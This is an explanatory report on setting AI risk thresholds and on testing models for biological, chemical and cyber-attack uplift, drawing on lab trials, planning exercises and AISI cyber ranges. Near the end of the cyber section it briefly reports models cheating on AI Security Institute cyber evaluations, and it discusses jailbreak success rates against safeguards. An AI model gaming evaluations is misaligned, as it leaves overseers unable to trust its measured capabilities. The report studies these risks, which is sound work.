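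The EU has a more flexible remedy. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users and the quality of its training data. This works only if the Commission learns about the model by some means other than the threshold, such as reports from researchers or national testing institutes.

### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

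Once a model is under examination, the regulator has to decide what level of capability is too dangerous. Companies usually set this threshold by describing an ability that seems alarming, such as giving a beginner significant help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk without stating how likely or severe the harm would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes first deciding how much risk is tolerable, then working out what capability would exceed it.

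The regulator first sets a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Such limits are common in other industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should be no more than 1 in a billion per hour of flight. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, a company whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

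The regulator also has to decide which harms count, over what period and where. If it counts only harm within 12 months, it will miss a weapon that takes several years to build. The acceptable level of risk is a moral and political choice, and other industries have no common standard to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

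Next, the regulator builds a risk model, which maps the path from the AI model's ability to the harm. It covers who might try to cause the harm, what they would need besides the AI model, and what might stop them. Nobody can map every path for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few important scenarios.

Finally, the regulator uses the map to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit, and sets the capability threshold there. The map can also show which safeguards would bring the risk back down, so the regulator can set the threshold and the response together. Koessler and colleagues found that companies in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely this was. That can make a threshold too strict, because an attacker may lack other things needed to cause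 the harm.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. A regulator is worried about a type of attack that would kill about 1,000 people. It decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 1 in 1,000, which equals about one additional expected death a year.

The regulator estimates that five groups a year would attempt the attack with the model's help. Even a group that solved all the technical problems would still have to get materials, avoid the police and carry out the attack, and the regulator thinks 1 in 1,000 would manage this. The remaining quantity is the uplift in a group's chance of solving the technical problems:

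added yearly risk = 5 × 1/1,000 × uplift

The added risk reaches the limit of 1 in 1,000 when the uplift is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. This is also the uplift over the internet alone in the hypothetical enzyme trial described earlier. If that trial were a good proxy for the technical work, the model would be at the threshold.

The regulator's least certain estimate is probably the share of groups that would overcome the other obstacles, because such attacks are too rare to provide much evidence. The table shows the threshold if this estimate is ten times too high or too low. The last column shows the threshold with safeguards that stop nine groups in ten from getting the model's help.

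| Share of groups that overcome the other obstacles | Uplift that reaches the limit | The same, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | No possible uplift | No possible uplift |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 points | No possible uplift |
| 1 in 100 | 2 points | 20 points |

In the top row, even a model that raised every group's chance of success from zero to 100% would add only half the permitted risk, so the regulator would have no reason to restrict it. In the bottom row, an uplift of 2 percentage points is too much, and a trial with 30 people in each group could not reliably detect it, because one extra success changes a group's success rate by more than 3 points. The model is the same in all three rows and the obstacles are outside it, so the regulator could not learn which row is right by testing the model more carefully.

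The choice of limit matters just as much. If the regulator kept its original estimates but adopted the loosest of the acceptable levels for 1,000 deaths, a one-in-a-million chance per year, the capability threshold would fall to 0.02 percentage points. In practice, any measurable help from the model would exceed that.

### Safety margins and moving baselines

A regulator that waits until a test shows 20 points may act too late. The test may have understated the model's ability, or the developer may improve the model before the next test. The regulator can allow for this with a safety margin, which is the gap between the level that triggers a response and the level that would be intolerable. In the example, the regulator might require safeguards at 10 points.

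Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. Some regulators are stricter still about large accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the permitted probability of an accident falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. A margin will require some developers to add protections to models that were tolerable without them.

A trigger at 10 points protects against a test that found only half of the true uplift, but not against the tenfold error in the table, which would put the intolerable level at 2 points. Margins are therefore most useful against testing errors and delay. If the risk model could be badly wrong, the regulator needs better evidence about its other inputs.

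The baseline for measuring risk can also change. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to measure how much a model increases risk, and to state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they found no agreement on whether the baseline should include AI systems that people can already use, or whether a company should count only its competitors' systems or its own as well.

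Suppose a developer releases three models in a row, each giving an attacker 8 points more than the last, and older models spread until everyone has them. If the regulator compares each release with its predecessor, every model falls well below the 20-point threshold. But the third model gives an attacker 24 points more than they would have without AI. The same problem arises if each company uses its competitors' models as the baseline.

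A regulator can measure how much a model helps attackers against two baselines, having no AI and having only current models. The comparison with no AI shows how much help attackers now have in total, which matters for public defences such as checking orders for dangerous materials. The comparison with current models shows what would change if the regulator blocked the model's release. If attackers already have a lot of help and the model adds little, restricting that model alone will achieve little, and the regulator needs measures that apply to every developer or that do not depend on developers.

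### If-then commitments

A threshold has little effect if nobody has decided what happens when a model crosses it. An if-then commitment specifies in advance how a company or regulator will respond if a model has a certain capability. A company that has already written down which risks are unacceptable will find it harder to decide that one of them is acceptable after spending a fortune on a model.

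In December 2026 RAND published a framework of this kind, *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. Lee and colleagues found that no existing mechanism ties protective measures to specific advances in these tools, and that current rules cannot respond to new hazards in near real time. They link several hazardous capabilities to risk thresholds and then to policy responses, including steps that governments can take before a capability arrives. Because capabilities trigger the responses, the framework can cover small tools that a compute filter misses.

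As a harmless example, a regulator might decide that if half of an enzyme-design tool's designs work when chemists make them, the developer may offer the tool only to users whose identity it has checked. Building a system for checking users takes time, so an earlier trigger, when one design in five works, could require the developer to start building it. The safety margin between the two triggers is meant to leave enough time to prepare the response.

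Biosecurity specialists seem to favor this approach. Participants in workshops for RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly supported if-then frameworks and wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with specific, measurable indicators. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) also calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis, and for more than voluntary safeguards. Their support is not evidence that if-then commitments hold under commercial pressure.

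If-then commitments often define the action less precisely than the threshold that triggers it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company should pair each level of risk with a measurable level of protection, and pause development or release if it cannot achieve that protection. For example, a company could promise that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around its safeguards will succeed. None of the 12 companies in the study had set a number like this for misuse safeguards. Many of their policies promised to develop protections later, or said that the company "may consider" a step as significant as pausing.

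### How precise thresholds should be, and who should set them

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

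Few companies put numbers on their capability thresholds. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on this criterion, often because they relied on undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI and xAI put numbers on severity (xAI's are more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse), but neither states what probability of such an event it would accept. The first step of the method that Koessler and colleagues propose requires this probability.

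These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than that. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its policy. The study predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. Even so, readers can easily check the lack of numbers against the policies themselves, and this finding does not depend on how the researchers weighted their criteria.

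Adding more numbers would not necessarily improve the thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates of AI risk rest mostly on risk models and expert opinion, which are especially unreliable for rare and extreme events. The figure of 20 percentage points in the worked example looks exact but could as easily have been 2. Companies also have a reason to choose favourable inputs, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could use the uncertainty to get the result it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

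One proposal is to let risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. An estimate above the limit might require a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to pay for deeper tests by outsiders, but the decision about release would also depend on other evidence. To make the estimates harder to manipulate, a regulator could ask different experts to estimate different steps on the path to harm, so that no one person controls the final figure.

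This seems right for now, but the calculation is still worth doing. A regulator that chooses the words "meaningful uplift" has also made assumptions about how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed, but nobody can challenge them because they aren't written down. The calculation is most useful for showing which assumption matters most, and therefore where to look for better evidence.

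Experts are divided on how binding numerical thresholds should be. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), from Oxford, GovAI and the OECD, invited 379 specialists, of whom 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements in late 2024 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support for numerical thresholds was moderate, at an average of 0.62, and almost a third of the answers were neutral. The statement that exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release averaged exactly 0.

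They were clearer about who should not set the thresholds:

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Two of the statements with the most support were that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how people set them (1.54). Participants from the private sector slightly opposed using compute to choose models for closer examination (−0.17), while other participants supported it (0.79).

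The survey reflects the views of a particular group of specialists, many of them from the OECD's own network of AI experts. It included no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made them seem more widely accepted than they are. Schuett also co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the source of several of the survey's definitions.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds, because the public bears the harm and companies have an incentive to tolerate too much of it. This is compatible with the panels that the experts preferred, if a panel advises and a public authority decides. Involving both developers and governments also has a practical basis. In the worked example, the developer is in the best position to measure the uplift, but governments hold the intelligence about how many groups might attempt an attack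 and what would stop them, and the answer depended most on those estimates.

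## Testing for help with biological and chemical weapons

Uplift is the one quantity in the worked example that evaluators can measure by testing a model. In biology and chemistry, they estimate it with four kinds of test. Knowledge questions check whether a model knows the relevant science, and expert-level problems check whether it can do work that normally takes a specialist. In planning exercises, people write a plan with or without the model, and in laboratory trials they carry out harmless proxy tasks.

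The tests become more realistic and slower in that order, but not always more expensive. The largest laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of the researchers who ran it (METR, 2026), compared with an estimated $0.4 million for a leading set of virology problems and $2.9 million for a broader set of biology questions. But a developer can rerun a question set on every new model, whereas four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial.

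### Testing the model alone

Knowledge tests are most informative when a model fails them, because a model that can't answer questions about a field is unlikely to help anyone work in it. According to METR, companies could until recently cite scores below those of human experts as evidence that a model was safe. Leading models now outscore experts on most of these tests. A high score shows only that the model has the information, so the tests no longer help to rule out danger.

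The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is harder because it covers the practical problems that virologists face in the laboratory. Each question offers several statements, and the model must select all the correct ones. The experts who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and help from colleagues. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of them on questions from their own specialities.

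This result contributed a lot to concern about biological weapons, but it is easy to overestimate what it shows. The experts averaged only about 22%, so a model could beat nearly all of them and still get many questions wrong. Experts also wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not notice the failure or know which details matter.

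Other tests give the model a job to do. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three tasks that combine biology with programming, such as writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent tested did better than the median expert on all three. The researchers also ran code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot in three experiments, and the robot assembled DNA correctly. So a good score on a computer-based test can carry over to the laboratory when a robot does the handling, although somebody still needs the robot and the materials.

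### Planning exercises

None of these tests measures uplift, because no person uses the model in them. In a planning exercise, evaluators ask people to plan a dangerous project on paper, give some of them the model, and have experts score the results. RAND and OpenAI published early planning exercises in 2024. Anthropic has since run several, and the start-up Reflection ran one for its model Beam in 2026. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects many of the results.

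| Exercise | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet alone | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 (GPT-4) | 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students | Internet alone | Accuracy up by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, neither significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A small group of novices | Internet alone | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4 |
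| Anthropic, 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 33 PhD-level biologists | Internet alone | Average score of 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, a significant difference |
| Reflection, 2026 (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | A small number of novices | Another model, Kimi K3 | Too small for a statistically significant result |

The two exercises from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. They could not show that chatbots added nothing to a search engine, though people often cited them as evidence of this. A result is "not significant" when chance could easily have produced it, and with RAND's 15 teams, only a very large effect would have been significant. RAND's participants also used the public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests, so the exercise measured capability and safeguards together. OpenAI gave its participants a research version that refused less.

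Later models made a clearer difference. Anthropic's 2025 results contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. In the 2026 exercise, even trained biologists did much better with a model, although the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

Reflection's exercise was narrower, because every participant had an AI model. It compared an early version of Beam with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so it could show only how much help Beam gives beyond a model that people can already use. The graders checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to succeed in a laboratory.

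A planning exercise can show little more than whether a plan contains the necessary elements. Graders can't tell whether the plan's author could carry it out, or whether someone with a flawed plan would find the mistake in the lab and ask the model how to fix it.

### Novices at a computer

Two trials published in February 2026 tested beginners on a much larger scale, and their results seem to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people with no scientific training answered the written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one long task under one of these two conditions. Participants could use several leading models at once and had up to 13 hours for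 the longest tasks.

With the models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. The researchers' figure of 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with the models divided by the odds without them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with the models also beat the experts on two of the three other sets with expert scores.

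Novices using the models often did worse than the models did alone. On one set of molecular biology questions, the novices averaged 25% and the models alone averaged 49%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

One long virology task showed no uplift. Participants scored 58% without the models and 53% with them. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that described the underlying method, so participants had to interpret a source instead of finding one. The researchers suspect that this left less room for the models to help. The task also had other flaws, including a missing instruction and some refusals by the models. Still, the result suggests that evaluators can shrink the measured uplift by giving the comparison group good materials.

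The trial covered a wide range of problems, but its written results come from only ten participants. Some of the 57 people had experience testing AI models, so they may have been better at using them than a typical beginner.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of what beginners can physically do. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

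Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a list of goals but no instructions, so they had to work out how to do each task and which materials to use. All the materials were low-risk. The scientists who assessed the work did not know which group had produced it. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure of success, which was completing three core tasks that together stand in for making a virus.

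Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Making a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
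| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with the models and five without them completed all the core tasks. With numbers this small, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the true success rate with the models could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times the internet group's rate.

Even at the top of this range, about 17% of the people with models would have finished, an uplift of roughly 11 percentage points. In the worked example, the capability threshold was 20 points on the regulator's original estimates and 2 points on the more pessimistic ones. A result like this would put a model below the first threshold, but it could not show that the model was below the second.

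The results showed signs of a smaller benefit. People with the models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimate that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

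The trial was too small for a task this hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other people were also too optimistic about the novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to forecast the results. The median forecast was 12% without the models and 27% with them. The virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%, while people with a strong record in forecasting expected 8% and 16%.

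Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. When the researchers asked them to imagine a repeat of the study in which 25% of people succeeded with newer models and 5% without, the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles too.

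### Why good answers made little difference at the bench

Part of the explanation is that people don't get all the help a model can give. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found this in medicine. Models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of test cases, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group.

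To make a virus, a person must succeed at every core task, so help with one adds little if the others remain hard. In the laboratory trial, the success rate for growing cells was about a quarter higher with the models. That alone would have raised the share of people finishing all three tasks from 6.6% to about 8%, or roughly one more person in a group of 76.

Researchers disagree about what made the other tasks so hard. Some think the obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, people with access to the models came to think the models helped them less, while people without access increasingly believed the models would have helped.

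But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a study by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The study covered the DNA task, which begins with a design decision that needs no laboratory skill. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing the right materials, but many had asked for several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

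Of the 29 people who had a workable design, 12 (41%) succeeded at the hands-on part, compared with 16% for the task as a whole. The others might have done worse even with a workable design, since the people who got the design right were probably more able to begin with. Participants therefore had trouble with both the hands-on work and the design, which doesn't depend on hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and that they handle badly worded questions better.

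How long the remaining obstacle would last is also disputed. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks without a teacher, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. It cites as evidence the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the high-school students who enter genetic engineering competitions.

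Most of those people had teachers and working laboratories, so they are weak evidence about someone learning alone. The trial is better evidence, and it partly supports the argument. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult for this reason. But very few completed the later tasks, and eight weeks was too short to show whether more would have done so eventually.

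The trial could also have missed uplift because participants used the models badly. They had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. METR thinks trials of this kind might underestimate what people could do with more practice, or with software built around the models. But the participants who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells than the others, which is some evidence that more use alone would not have been enough.

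Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain any materials. Some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a single project.

On balance, the trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists within two months. It is much weaker evidence about the models on sale at the end of 2026. The forecasters expected the success rate with AI to change only slightly, to 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, but they had overestimated the models once and may have overcorrected. MATS's *Active Site*, a project description for a research fellowship, mentions a new study of novices in 2026, and Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

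### People who already have some training

Almost all the laboratory evidence concerns beginners, who may not be the people a model helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed and breadth. The planning exercises loosely fit this idea. In OpenAI's exercise, the biologists gained more than the students, and Anthropic found a large effect among biologists in 2026.

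Trials of experts are harder to run. METR notes that experts are difficult to recruit, and that success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. The work also needs more careful oversight. Models may still lack some of experts' judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) found that the best agents met only about 41% of the criteria when they had to choose a laboratory's next experiment.

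A regulator whose definition covers well-resourced teams can't rely on reassuring results from tests with novices. Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate about whether models mainly help people who already have expertise or enable people who don't.

### The official assessments

Bengio and colleagues finished the second *International AI Safety Report* before the laboratory trial's results came out. They concluded that controlled studies and new question sets suggest AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies were needed to confirm it. They were also unsure whether current tests overestimate or underestimate the risk, since most tests examine a single model while an attacker could combine several. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models as a precaution, though Anthropic and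 OpenAI acknowledged that they had no definitive evidence that their models had dangerous abilities.

The laboratory trial is one of the larger studies that Bengio and colleagues were waiting for, and it weakens their conclusion about beginners doing physical work. It does not affect the finding about computer work, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed.

Britain's AISI similarly judged in 2025 that the models had overtaken PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting. With tools such as search, they could also design workable laboratory procedures. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a newer concern, that AI agents could reconstruct biological design tools from the partial details some developers publish. In some cases developers withhold the rest to prevent misuse, and agents with this ability would weaken that protection. AISI built a test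 of this ability with SecureBio and expects agents to improve at it. AISI gives its findings directly to AI companies, British officials and allied governments, so a regulator with access to these findings may know considerably more than the public does.

### Chemistry

Chemical weapons have received less attention than biological weapons. Most of the human trials collected in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* cover only biology. Treaties and secrecy make research difficult in both fields, so a more likely reason for the gap is that a disease, unlike a chemical, can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. Researchers worried about the worst outcomes therefore tend to start with biology. But a chemical attack could still exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, which is much lower than those outcomes.

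The most substantial public test is DualChem, which the company Scale AI released in October 2026. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions written by chemists, each of which could come from an honest researcher or from someone planning harm. CAISSI, the American testing centre, and other government experts helped decide what the questions should cover.

Scale AI tested more than 30 models. They answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. The company also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, whose scores rose from about 32% to about 48% with AI assistance. These participants closely match the people with a basic technical background described in company thresholds. Sehwag's announcement omits the number of participants, so readers cannot tell how precise the 16-point gain is.

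As in biology, people using a model scored well below the best model working alone. It is not known whether the gain would carry over to a laboratory. The biology results are a reason for caution, but chemical work requires different skills and may have different bottlenecks. Active Site says it could extend its method to other skills, including chemical synthesis.

DualChem also tested whether models recognise risky questions. They often did, but answered most of those questions anyway, so a model's warning about a question is no sign that it will withhold the answer. Answering isn't necessarily a mistake, because the questions are ambiguous by design and a model that refused them all would be useless to honest chemists. The models' ratings of how serious a question was agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

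### Why a safeguard score does not measure capability

Some published scores for biological and chemical risk measure how well a model's safeguards work rather than what the model knows. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, gives 54 models separate scores for chemical and biological misuse. Each score is the chance that a single attempt to get round the model's safeguards will succeed. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemistry and 2.9% for biology, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

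A regulator can't conclude from these figures that Gemini 4 Neon knows more about weapons than GPT-6.2 Astra. To estimate the danger, the regulator needs to know both how often users get past a model's safeguards and how useful the help they then receive is. A small, outdated model might have nothing useful to offer even if its safeguards fail on every attempt. A very capable model could provide expert help even if its safeguards fail only once in a hundred attempts.

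The scores also look more reassuring than they should, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice the pattern and close the account, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. In the computer-based trial, which left the models' ordinary safeguards in place, Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of the people with AI access gave no sign of having trouble with those safeguards.

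For an open-weight model, a good safeguard score offers even less comfort, since users who download the model can remove the safeguards altogether.

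## Testing for cyber attack capability

Cyber ability is easier to measure than biological ability, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. If the task is to retrieve a protected file, the computer checks whether the model retrieved it, and no expert has to judge whether a plan looks workable. The test can also be close to a real attack, because a simulated company network can run the same software as a real one, while the novices in the biology trials had to practise on harmless substitutes. CSIS adds that developers train models heavily on skills that are easy to check, such as coding. Cyber ability is one of these skills, so it has improved quickly.

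Evaluators don't need to recruit participants either, because a model can carry out most of a cyber attack itself. Its score when working alone therefore predicts what an unskilled user could do with it better than such scores did in the biology trials.

Each run is also far quicker and cheaper than a laboratory trial. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes a run in which an OpenAI model broke into a simulated company network in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50 in model usage. But Britain's AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing that network, so a good test still takes a lot of work to create.

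### What the tests measure

The simplest tests are isolated challenges, or "capture the flag" exercises. The evaluator hides a piece of data, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. Each challenge measures one skill. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

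An average score shows little once models solve nearly all of these challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% in two categories where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already scored 94% and 85%. In a third category, evasion, the new model scored 52% and its predecessor 51%. An attacker needs evasion to stay hidden in a well-monitored network, so a regulator should ask for the score in each category.

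Other tests use flaws in real software. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These discoveries are stronger evidence of skill than the perfect score, because the model can't have memorised them. They also gave OpenAI dangerous information about software in everyday use, and OpenAI began passing it to the software's maintainers.

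The most realistic tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps across its attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model. A model that averages 16 steps is less than halfway to a full takeover, because later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed explains of a similar test.

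| AISI range | Model | Attempts that solved the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
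| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A failure on a range can be misleading. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the model was still making progress as it approached the limit. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which solved The Last Ones twice as often and Cooling Tower for the first time. A regulator therefore can't assume that a result for one version of a model applies to the next, even if the name hasn't changed.

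A regulator can also read too much into a success, because the first two ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They had no defenders or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

AISI built Zero Energy to remove some of these doubts. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with no intentional way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to solve it, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both models made or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry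 de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". If a regulator wrote a particular range into its rules, the test could be obsolete before the rules took effect.

Automatic scoring can check a model's answer without checking how the model got it. A model that uses a forbidden shortcut then gets credit for a skill it hasn't shown, though the shortcut may reveal a different one. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of what the model did, which takes some of the expert judgement that automatic scoring was supposed to replace.

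### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and judged it too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the company also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which did modestly better on cyber tests.

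The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI results showing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests. Some sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating pointed to this similarity. It suggests that Mythos Preview was not unique, but a second model with the same dangerous skill is little reassurance. AISI thought cyber ability was increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently.

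AI models' cyber capabilities also grew faster than AISI expected. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was unclear whether their results reflected a new trend or a single jump.

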